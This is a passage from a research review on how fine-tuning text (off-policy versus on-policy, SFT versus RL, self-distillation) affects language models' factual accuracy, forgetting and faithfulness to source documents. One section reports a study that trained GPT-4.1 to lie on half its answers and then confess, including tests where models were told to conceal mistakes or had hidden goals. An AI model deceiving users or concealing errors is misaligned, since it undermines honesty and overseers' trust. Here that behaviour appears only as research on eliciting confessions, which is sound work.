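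The experts traced 87% of 1,000 wrong phrases to a related training example when fine-tuning had updated every weight, and 13.9% of 500 when it had used LoRA. These percentages don't measure how often either model made errors. The tracing also depends on human judgement, and finding a phrase in a related example doesn't prove that the example caused the error. Proving that would require removing the example and training again. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but both methods used the same one here, so the LoRA models may have borrowed less from the training examples because fine-tuning changed them too little.

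According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and others showed that after a model learns new facts, it becomes much more likely to produce the names in those facts, even in irrelevant contexts. A summariser could therefore include a name from one training document in the summary of another.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that training on long, detailed answers led the model to write long answers and to invent details when it lacked knowledge. They had GPT-4 shorten the training answers without adding anything, and the model trained on the shorter versions made fewer factual errors. Shorter answers contain fewer claims that could be wrong, so part of the improvement may come from length alone.

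### When more accurate text makes a less accurate model

If training text is harmful because the model can't support it, fine-tuning on more accurate text could make a model less accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found such a case in *FLAME*. They had Llama-2-7B write biographies of 500 people in two ways, from memory and with retrieved documents in its prompt. They then fine-tuned the original model separately on each set, without the documents, and tested both resulting models on 183 other people. They measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a biography into separate facts and gives the percentage that are correct.

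| Model | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, the model's own better and worse biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies with documents preferred to those from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

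The same model wrote both sets of biographies, but it had documents to work from for only one set, which makes that set off-policy. Training on the more accurate set produced a less accurate model, although with SFT the difference was only 2.2 points.

With DPO the gap was 18.1 points, but those two runs differ in more than the information used. In the first, the preferred and rejected biographies were both the model's own samples, ranked by FActScore. In the second, every preferred biography drew on documents and every rejected one didn't, so the model could learn to favour whatever set the two groups apart, such as obscure details. It stated about 48 facts per biography, compared with 36 in the first run.

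Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on general instructions, once with human answers and once with the model's own. On biographies, the model scored 44.7 after training on the human text and 48.5 after training on its own. But on another set of 141 factual questions, it scored slightly higher after training on the human text, with 54.4 against 53.3. People write in a different style from the model, so this comparison can't show that unfamiliar facts caused the differences in scores.

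### Wrong answers the model would not have given

In a LessWrong post from a spring 2026 research programme, Chaurasia, Tan and Li made a closer comparison using a method for teaching models to admit lies. In each training dialogue, the model answers a factual question and then says truthfully whether it lied. Half the answers are wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on two versions of the same 488 questions. The on-policy version used wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had itself given when sampled ten times, while the off-policy version used wrong options it had never chosen.

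They then tested the models on other questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly before training. The off-policy model got 48% of them wrong, the on-policy model 11% and the untrained model 9%. (The post's summary gives the untrained model's figure as "essentially 0%"; the 9% may reflect variation between samples.) A model trained with the original version of the method, which also uses outside answers, got 43% wrong.

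Both versions had the same number of false answers, so the difference comes from which false answers they were. The off-policy errors are unusual, though, because the dialogues taught GPT-4.1 to give answers it never gave, on questions it answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. Chaurasia and colleagues attribute the damage to training the model to lie half the time, and the model's 48% error rate is close to that proportion. In the on-policy version, the model only had to repeat mistakes it already made. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to contradict what it knows, which is different from learning to imitate a journalist who adds a true date from memory.

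The off-policy model was also much better at the method's purpose. In one test, the models were told to defend a given answer and conceal any mistake, then asked whether the answer was true. The off-policy model's confession rate was 48 points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, compared with 5 points for the on-policy model. The off-policy model also disclosed hidden goals much more reliably when it acted as a tutor. Chaurasia and colleagues couldn't explain the advantage, though they found that it didn't depend on how strongly the model had favoured its own wrong answers. These results all come from one model, and mostly from one training run per version.

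### From facts to sources

Except for the work on XSum, these studies measure factuality rather than faithfulness, because their models answer from memory. Some training text can make a model less faithful to its source even if it does little harm to factuality.

| Detail in the target summary | Likely effect on factuality | Likely effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| In the document, whether or not the model knows it | Little harm | Little harm, and practice in using the source |
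| Not in the document, but known to the model | Little harm | The model learns to add things |
| Neither in the document nor known | The model learns to guess | The model learns to add things, many of them false |

The blind-guess argument should also apply to summarization. A model that can't find a detail in the document or in memory is like one given an unfamiliar question, and it can lower its loss only by learning which details summaries usually contain. XSum fits this argument well, although no one has yet shown that models trained on documents use the absence of a detail as a cue the way Kang and colleagues' models used unfamiliarity.

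The evidence on forgetting is less relevant to faithfulness. A model that has forgotten when a bridge was built can still copy the bridge's closing date from a report. Forgetting would mostly turn true additions to a summary into false ones. That makes the summary less accurate but no less faithful, because details missing from the source are unfaithful even when they are true.

Gekhman and colleagues' model learned unknown facts slowly because it had to memorise each one. Adding a year is a single pattern repeated across thousands of summaries, so a model could learn it early. Stopping training early might therefore protect faithfulness less than it protected factual knowledge.

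Faithfulness also needs different remedies. Lin and colleagues reduced errors by training on what the model already knew, but a model's own summary can add a date from memory that isn't in the document, just as a journalist's can. Developers would have to remove any detail the document doesn't support from the training text, even if the model knows it. They could keep details the model doesn't know if the document contains them. The biographies that harmed Llama-2-7B drew on retrieved documents. If the training input had included those documents, the same biographies could have taught the model to use its sources.

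## Experiments that change only who wrote the training text

Several experiments come close to isolating the policy gap by keeping the questions the same and changing whose answers the model learns from. They measure forgetting, the loss of skills the model had before training, such as mathematics or following instructions, but none measures faithfulness to a document. Keeping to a source is arguably one of these skills, so the results are relevant, but a model could keep its mathematics score and still become less faithful, or the reverse.

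### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o answered the chemistry questions, and the researchers kept only answers with the right final result. For RL, the model answered the same questions itself and earned a reward for each correct answer. The researchers measured forgetting in the language models with six unrelated tests, including tests of general knowledge and programming.

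Training a model harder usually improves the new skill but erodes more of the old ones, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones. Models trained with SFT reached similar accuracy but lost much more of their old skills, especially after training on mathematics. The trade-off was the same when the researchers repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

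To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used an image classifier small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it on digits alone and counted any label of the right parity as correct, so any even digit was a right answer for a picture of a 4. They could therefore choose from many sets of correct labels, including one that labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

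How much the classifier forgot about clothing depended almost entirely on how far its answers about digits had moved:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, and $x$ is an input from the new task. A curve fitted to this KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence in the other direction explained 93%, while measures of change in the weights explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the curve explained 71%.

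The researchers then identified the correct labels closest to the starting model's own answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on data from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off, even though that data was off-policy. Neither result fits the idea that SFT, or text from outside the model, is harmful in itself.

RL stays close to the starting model because it can only reward answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model's summary of the Eastgate report is faithful in 40% of samples. Discarding the unfaithful samples leaves a distribution $q$ over the faithful ones, and

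$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$$

No distribution that is always faithful is closer to the starting model. If the model instead learns to reproduce one faithful summary by a journalist, which it originally gave a probability of 0.001, the distance is $-\log 0.001 \approx 6.9$. Both models are always faithful on this report, but the one that copies the journalist has moved much further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the nearest solution, under assumptions that neural networks meet only approximately.

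Training on one task can also change how a model processes unrelated text. The researchers took SFT and RL models with similar accuracy and compared how they represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same as the starting model, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56. This is a reason to expect effects on new documents, although a changed representation is not necessarily worse.

### Separating the writer from the wrong answers

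In RL, unlike in SFT, the model writes the answers itself, and its wrong answers serve as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry questions.

| Method | Who wrote the answers | Trains against wrong answers? | Forgetting at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, the RL method used for the language models | The model itself | Yes | Little |
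| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Little |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO | Other models | Yes | Much more |
| SFT | GPT-4o | No | Much more |

Negative examples made little difference. What separated the methods was whether the model learned from its own answers.

The most informative comparison is between 1–0 Reinforce and SFT, because 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. But the two differ in more than who wrote the answers, because SFT used the same GPT-4o answers throughout training, whereas 1–0 Reinforce drew new ones from the current model at every step.

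### Old samples and fresh ones

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested whether the samples have to be fresh. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, general knowledge, or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They measured the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, a mathematics test, and two safety tests. The SFT models learned only from correct answers, written either by Llama-3.3-70B or by the models themselves before training. The RL models learned from new samples throughout training.

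The table gives the results for the two smallest models. Each cell shows the loss in percentage points, with the estimated KL divergence from the starting model in brackets.

| Model and training task | SFT on own old answers | SFT on Llama-70B's answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
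| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

In three of the six rows, a model forgot more after training on its own old answers than after training on Llama-70B's. So it isn't enough for the model to have written the text at some point.

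The table also weakens the case for KL divergence as the explanation. RL had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But in four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger divergence forgot less. Across all the runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. Pooling tasks with such different scales probably lowers the correlation, and the estimates come from only 100 examples each. Comparisons within a row avoid the scale problem, though some of the differences are small.

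Chen and colleagues then had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass over the training questions. After several rounds, these models were at least as accurate as models trained with SFT on Llama-70B's answers, and they forgot little or nothing. Models trained with SFT on answers saved from an RL run also forgot little. Writing new answers once per pass therefore seems to give much of the benefit of on-policy training with less compute.

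### Why a model drifts on its own samples

SFT on a model's own samples should change nothing on average, provided the samples are fresh at every step and the average covers everything the model might write. A real dataset contains only a few samples, so a model's own answers can still do this much damage.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write that the Eastgate bridge "closed" or "shut", and 12 of its 20 sampled summaries happen to use "closed". Repeated training on these summaries pushes the probability of "closed" towards 60%. The effect is larger for whole summaries. The model may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a particular summary, but the SFT loss keeps falling until the model reproduces it with certainty.

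The samples also become off-policy after the first update. Zhao and colleagues note that a gap between the data and the model would therefore reopen during training even if their rewriting of the mathematics solutions were perfect. Training only on correct answers also changes the model, because the selected answers differ from what it would normally write. Drawing new samples during training prevents the model from fitting the chance features of one fixed set. This probably explains much of the benefit of refreshing the data, though Chen and colleagues' experiments don't isolate this effect.

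They explain the contrast between SFT and RL differently. They treat SFT as minimising forward KL and RL as minimising reverse KL. Forward KL encourages coverage, so one might expect SFT to preserve old skills better than RL. They test this in a simulation where bell curves on a number line represent the model's outputs.

1. The model starts with two curves, one for old knowledge with 75% of the probability and one for the new task with 25%.
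2. The target has its old-knowledge curve in almost the same place, but its new-task curve lies 3 units to the right of the model's.
3. Training continues until the model's overlap with the target's new-task curve has risen by 0.9, where 1 is complete overlap.

Forward KL first stretched the new-task curve, then shifted probability from the old one to cover the gap, which reduced the overlap with old knowledge by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the new-task curve across and left the old one mostly unchanged. But when the model had only one curve, it lost less of the overlap with forward KL (0.64) than with reverse KL (0.70). Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was further away. The simulation shows how RL could preserve old skills, but whether it does depends on how a real model stores them.

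Some of the forgetting may not be a loss of ability. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 on ordinary chat requests fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on the arithmetic puzzle, but was 42.0% after RL on the same puzzle. It is very unlikely that two passes over 10,000 puzzles erased everything the model needed for conversation. The model may instead have begun to treat every request like a puzzle.

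### Chat answers from other models

The researchers who trained models on their own pirate-style answers also tested more directly whether such losses reflect missing ability or bad habits. They trained several student models on off-model data, giving each one another model's answers to everyday requests from the Alpaca collection. Each student then attempted 200 problems from each of four tests. With so few problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so only large changes are informative.

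The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Some did much worse on two sets of mathematics problems, with the largest losses on the hardest ones. Removing the few mathematics questions from the training data made no difference. An MMLU answer is only one token, while solving a hard mathematics problem takes many steps.

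The researchers considered four explanations.

**A weak teacher**, whose poorer performance a student might learn to imitate, explains at most part of the loss. Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are, and a line fitted to all the pairs predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good. The teacher's ability still seemed to matter somewhat, but this pattern came mainly from the Llama models, which were both poor at mathematics and harmful as teachers.

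**Improbable text.** Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

A text's perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and rises as the tokens become less probable. The perplexity of the teacher's answers was only weakly related to the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher had higher perplexity for the students than its chat answers, yet did much less harm. This is evidence against the theory that large updates on improbable tokens are the main cause of the damage.

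The researchers trained the student on a mix of its own answers and the teacher's, with a different label in the prompt for each kind. After training, the student did as well as before under the label for its own answers and worse only under the teacher's label. Random damage to the weights should have made it worse under both labels. The difference between labels also appeared in two Qwen models when training updated every weight, but not in Llama-70B.

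**An unfamiliar way of reasoning.** Qwen models normally set out mathematics with formatted equations, and often format chat answers in the same way. After training on Llama-8B's answers, they stopped. The researchers believe that students adopt the teacher's manner of working through a problem and are worse at using it. They regard each piece of their evidence as weak alone:

- A little SFT on chat answers that the student had written before the damage usually restored most of its mathematics performance.
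- Starting a damaged Qwen model's solution with a few words from the original Qwen helped it more than the same openings helped a Llama model.
- Qwen3 models lost less if the researchers trained only their final answers and then let them reason separately before answering a test problem.
- Showing some students the teacher's answers in the prompt during training, then removing them for the test, reduced the damage. Showing them another model's answers never did.

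Quick recovery is good evidence that the ability was still there. It doesn't prove that style was the problem, because training a student on its old answers also moves it back towards the starting model, so we would expect recovery under the distance explanation too.

The pirate answers complicate both explanations. Training a model on its own pirate answers, under an ordinary prompt, hardly changed its scores except on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate speech. Yet pirate talk is surely an unfamiliar style, and it should be improbable under an ordinary prompt. The style explanation can hold only if "style" means how the model orders its steps, checks its work and divides a problem, rather than its vocabulary. That is plausible, since a model can talk like a pirate and still reason in its usual way, but nobody measured the two aspects of style separately.

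### Putting the targets in the model's own words

If the teacher's wording or manner causes the problem, a developer could keep the content of the training answers and have the student reword them. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B-chat in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They gave the model each question with its original answer and asked it to write its own response, using the answer as a guide. For mathematics, they kept the original if the rewritten solution reached a different final answer. They then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers, without the originals in the prompt.

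Each cell in the table gives the percentage correct after SFT on the original answers, then after SFT on the rewritten ones.

| Training data | Tool use | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| Tool use | 34.8 → 36.6 | 21.5 → 29.1 | 9.8 → 15.2 |
| School mathematics | 17.9 → 17.9 | 31.9 → 34.4 | 12.2 → 14.6 |
| Programming | 3.6 → 8.0 | 23.2 → 24.9 | 18.9 → 18.3 |

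Rewriting the tool-use data prevented almost all of the loss in mathematics without reducing what the model learned about tools. It helped less with the programming data, where tool use still fell from 19.6% to 8.0%.

The effect on general chat was larger. After SFT on the original mathematics solutions, GPT-4 preferred the model's chat answers to those of an older OpenAI model in 23.4% of cases, compared with 66.0% before training. After SFT on the rewritten solutions, it preferred them in 66.7% of cases. The short original solutions may have taught the model to give short answers to everything, while the solutions it had rewritten were probably closer to its usual chat style.

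Zhao and colleagues replaced expert solutions in a mathematics dataset with the model's own. The model had ten attempts to solve each problem alone and, if those failed, ten more to retell the expert solution after seeing it. The expert's text stayed only where all of these attempts failed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this gave 28,752 independent solutions, 11,620 retold ones and 7,634 by experts. With Dynamic Fine-Tuning, average accuracy rose from 36.6% with the expert text alone to 38.8% when only the independent solutions were substituted, 38.4% when only the retold ones were, and 42.0% with both.

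A model that rewrites a text may also change its content, by leaving out confusing steps or adding an explanation, so the new text can be easier to learn from for reasons unrelated to wording. De la Fuente and Conmy's experiment partly controls for this by having both GPT-4.1 and Qwen rewrite GPT-4.1's drafts. Qwen's versions did less harm to Qwen. A summary also has no single final answer that could be used to check the rewrite. If the journalist's version contains an unsupported year, the model may copy it, so a developer would need to check every rewritten claim against the document.

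### Using the model as its own teacher

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) trains a student model on its own answers instead of fixed rewrites. The student answers a question without seeing the expert's answer. A copy of the same model, with the expert's answer in its prompt, then computes next-token probabilities at every position in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. In one experiment, a model learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones or unrelated abilities.

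*iSDFT* (2026) describes some versions of the method that use a fixed copy of the model as the teacher and others that use a moving average of the student's weights. It also notes that the method treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution at each position, so it puts as much weight as possible on learning the new material.

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep the expert's text but soften the target. Their teacher is also given the expert's answer and supplies probabilities at each position in it, so the student doesn't have to write anything during training. Suppose the expert wrote "mass" where the model would have written "weight". SFT treats every word except "mass" as equally wrong, while the softer target leaves some probability on "weight". At positions where the teacher was uncertain, the expert's token had an average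 probability of 0.10 before training, 0.94 after SFT and 0.86 after the softer training.

The table shows their results for tool use. The first number is accuracy on the new task, and the second is average accuracy on five general tests.

| Model | Before training | SFT | Self-distillation on the student's text | Self-distillation on the expert's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 |
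| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 60.8 / 60.4 | 71.1 / 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 35.1 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7 / 63.6 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 59.1 | 65.0 / 61.2 |

Softer targets on the expert's text improved learning more than they reduced forgetting. Self-distillation on the student's own text preserved general skills better for three of the four models, but some of that benefit may only reflect how little the models learned. Llama's score on the new task fell by more than 17 points. After training on biology, its accuracy on biology questions also fell, from 70.8% to 43.9%.

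Self-distillation can therefore damage the skill it is supposed to teach. However, these figures come from the developers of a competing method. They used forward KL for the older method because of a known problem in its published code, and gave every method the same number of training passes and the same batch size. Other settings might have avoided the collapse.

### What on-policy training costs

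On-policy training is slower because the model has to generate text throughout, and its success depends on what the model can already produce. Zhu and colleagues trained three models on questions about news that appeared after the models' original training. SFT raised their accuracy from at most 1.5% to between 35.5% and 48.3%. Self-distillation on the models' own text reached only 5.8% to 10.3%, because the models rarely wrote anything close to the right answer. This limitation should matter less for summarisation, where the facts are already in the document.

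The type of feedback also matters. In an example from the AI company Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, RL can teach a student that 21 is the wrong answer, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake. Similarly, a single faithfulness score for a summary doesn't identify "October" as the error. Feedback from a teacher on every token can be much more precise, if the teacher's probabilities are reliable.

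A teacher model's predictions become less reliable as the student's text gets longer. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* describes a test in which a 1.5-billion-parameter student began solutions to competition mathematics problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finished them. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less confident it was about the next token. The teacher stayed much more confident when continuing its own text. In training, raising the maximum length from about 3,000 to 9,000 tokens improved the student, but the benefit levelled off near 16,000 tokens and performance declined at 39,000.

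In reverse-KL distillation, the reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability for it minus the student's. When the teacher is unsure, it gives many tokens similar probabilities, so its part of the reward hardly distinguishes good choices from bad ones. A proposed remedy adds a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident at the next step. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score on six mathematics and programming tests by 2.57 points. A loss of confidence over thousands of tokens is a smaller concern for summaries, because most are far shorter than these solutions.

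Differences in style still matter when the student writes its own text. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student have compatible "thinking patterns" and the teacher has something new to teach the student.

### Distance moved, or an unfamiliar style?

The distance account better explains why RL causes so much less forgetting than SFT, and why SFT causes less forgetting when its targets lie close to the starting model. It does poorly at ranking different kinds of SFT in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and it doesn't explain why models get worse at mathematics but keep their multiple-choice knowledge. The style account explains that pattern and why the number lists were harmless, but it needs a fairly specific definition of style to accommodate the pirate answers. Both accounts could be partly right,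 since adopting a new way of reasoning is one kind of movement away from the starting model, and perhaps a particularly harmful one.

For faithfulness, the two accounts make different predictions.

| | If distance does the harm | If an unfamiliar way of working does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents suffer | Potentially any, with more errors as the model moves further | Mainly those that require several steps, such as combining distant passages or calculating how long a closure lasted |
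| Which training text is safe | Text close to what the model would write | Text that follows the model's usual steps, even in strange words |
| What repairs the damage | Anything that moves the model back towards its starting point | A few of the model's own answers, even on unrelated subjects |

An experimenter could test whether the loss of faithfulness depends only on how far fine-tuning moves a model. The model would summarise documents in pirate language while otherwise working in its usual way, and another model would summarise the same documents in plain language. After checking that both sets were equally faithful, the experimenter would fine-tune a separate copy of the first model on each. If the pirate summaries moved the model further but left it more faithful on new documents than the plain summaries did, distance alone could not be the cause. The experimenter would need to translate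 the pirate output into plain language before scoring it, so that the checker didn't penalise the vocabulary.

Neither account explains the habit of adding unsupported details, such as the year of an event, because a model could learn it without changing much overall or changing how it reasons.

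## Tests of whether trained models still follow their source

If a document agrees with what a model learned in training, the model can answer faithfully without using the document. Researchers therefore use documents that contradict what the model learned, so that its answer shows which it followed. In one such test, they ask the model for a phrase that ends in "heavy" and give it the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The model writes "heavy" if it follows the prompt and "fonder" if it follows the saying it learned.

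Several groups have run similar tests before, during and after fine-tuning. Their results suggest that a loss of faithfulness depends more on what the training data contains and what training rewards than on who wrote the text.

### Reliance on the document rises, then falls

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B while fine-tuning them on three general instruction datasets (Tulu, Alpaca and UltraChat). Besides the sayings, their tests used altered biographies of 500 real people and 400 questions about passages describing invented world events. They counted a model as following the document if its output contained the document's answer.

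As Llama-2-7B trained on Tulu, the share of answers that followed the document rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. For the invented events alone, the share rose from 40% to almost 90% before falling. The model's average score on four standard tests improved throughout. One of the four is a reading test, but it didn't reveal the decline because it doesn't test passages that conflict with what the model had learned.

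Goyal and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. On the sayings, the model's reliance on its source peaked well before the end of the first pass over the data, so overfitting to repeated examples did not cause the drop. Reliance still fell when they removed training facts that overlapped with the test questions, trained only on examples that came with a document, or told the model to prioritize the document.

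Their explanation depends on two kinds of training example. Suppose a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument she played. The model needs the passage to answer, because it has no prior information about her. If the passage and question are about Einstein instead, the model can answer from the passage or from memory.

The update to a target token's logit is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, so examples whose target tokens have low probability dominate the updates at first. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 examples with one-token answers.

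| | Passage needed | Memory is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 100 | 900 |
| Probability of the right answer, early | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Sum of the updates, early | 90 | 45 |
| Probability of the right answer, late | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Sum of the updates, late | 3 | 9 |

Early in training, two-thirds of the total update comes from examples like Emmy's, which teach the model to use the passage. Later, three-quarters comes from examples like Einstein's, and the model can reduce their remaining loss by relying on memory. A transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes, sum to 1, so more attention to Einstein's name leaves less for the passage.

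Goyal and colleagues derive this sequence for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. Llama's attention to the passage also rose and then fell during training on Alpaca, but they don't claim that this shift in attention caused the change in Llama's answers.

If this mechanism is right, replacing the training answers with the model's own would not help, because the model could produce its own answer about Einstein from memory as easily as the one in the training data. The experiments don't test this prediction, because every run used answers from fixed collections. Adding training examples with altered facts did help, but mainly on tests that resembled those examples.

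### A habit tied to the chat format

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found a related problem with documents that don't contradict the model. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long, irrelevant text and asked the model for it. They scored each answer by the share of the sentence's keywords in its first 100 tokens, then averaged the scores over 400 tests.

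Researchers compared eight open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, before and after their developers' instruction tuning. Most made more errors after tuning, but the errors became much rarer when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recalled 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it.

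The models could therefore still find the sentence, but the template made them less likely to use it. Similarly, the Qwen students did worse at mathematics only when the prompt included the teacher's label. With the template, the models also gave less attention to the user's text and more to the assistant's. When the researchers manually increased attention to the user's text, Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall rose to 93.8%, but its score on a harder reading test that requires arithmetic fell slightly.

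Wang and colleagues also suspect training examples that a model can answer without the user's text. To find the examples that do depend on it, they give each response a context-dependency score. For a response $Y_m$ in turn $m$ of a conversation, it is

$$s(Y_m) = \frac{1}{|Y_m|}\sum_{y\in Y_m}\;\max_{h}\sum_{x\in X_1\cup\dots\cup X_m}\mathrm{Att}_h(y,x)$$

Here $X_1$ to $X_m$ are the user's messages so far, and $\mathrm{Att}_h(y,x)$ is the attention from token $y$ to token $x$ in head $h$ of one middle layer. A head is one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer. For each response token, the formula uses the head with the most attention on the user's text. If those heads had 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 of their attention on the user's text for a three-token answer, the score would be 0.7.

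The remedy is to add a special marker to every training instruction whose response scores above a threshold, then fine-tune as usual. After training, adding the marker to a request prompts the model to rely on the user's text. Wang and colleagues report that this improved results for three models on four tasks that depend on a supplied text, without weakening general instruction following.

The marked and unmarked versions contain the same answers by the same writers, so here too the difference can't be due to who wrote them. The score is only a rough guide, because the user's messages include the question as well as any document, and a response could score highly even if the model attended only to the question.

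In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training Vicuna-7B, a chat model, only on tasks that need a document made it more faithful but reduced its instruction-following score by 37.9%. The trained model's shorter answers might explain part of the drop, but the score still fell considerably among answers of similar length.

*SelfAug* (2025) tries to limit the side effects of fine-tuning by keeping the fine-tuned model's probability distribution over the input tokens close to the original model's. This constrains how the model processes a document and doesn't require the model to write any training text. But the constraint doesn't cover the answer, so it wouldn't stop a model from learning to add a year that the document never mentions.

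### The same answers with different documents

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) most clearly separate the effect of a text's content from the effect of its author. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents. None, four or all of them were on the question's subject, and the rest were on the other three subjects. Every run used the same questions and target answers.

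The researchers then tested the models on new questions with documents that supported the right answer, documents that supported a wrong one, or no documents. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents were right, but worse when they were wrong or when there were none. The target answers were the same for all the models, so neither who wrote them nor how they were worded can explain these differences.

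Accuracy here measures whether answers are factually correct, so a model that repeats a wrong answer from a document scores lower even though it follows its source. Training with relevant documents probably made the models more faithful to their sources and, as a result, less accurate. This would help someone who wants a report of what a document says, but it might not help someone who wants the right answer.

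Uzunoglu and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model can store information in its weights or read it from the input. They prove that the least information a model must store to reach a given error rate cannot rise as the input gets longer:

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho) \quad\text{for } m > k$$

$\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ is the least information about the task that the weights must hold to keep the average error at or below $\rho$ with an input of length $k$. It cannot increase with $k$, because a model with a longer input could ignore the extra part and do what a model with a shorter input does. The proof shows that a model could store less, not that training makes it do so.

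The effect also depended on the task. The researchers trained small models on simple operations with worked examples in the prompt, then tested them with examples that followed a wrong rule. For operations on single bits and strings of characters, models trained with more examples per prompt relied more on the examples, but for arithmetic with remainders, the number of examples made no difference.

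This supports the part of Goyal and colleagues' explanation about the document's value. The model learns to use documents if they help with the answer during training, and to answer without them if they don't. The experiment doesn't compare this effect with that of changing the author, so it can't show which matters more.

### Documents that contradict a model's beliefs

Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents to test whether a model suppresses or reverses a plainly stated main claim, whereas unfaithfulness to the bridge report mostly meant adding or changing a detail by mistake. The documents average 264 words and are written in the style of a report on a large scientific study. In one pair, the first document says that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, and the second says that they sleep best and most safely on their stomachs.

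A model that faithfully reports 96% of the claims it agrees with and 70% of those it disagrees with has a FaithGap of 26 percentage points. A model that makes mistakes at random should have a gap near zero.

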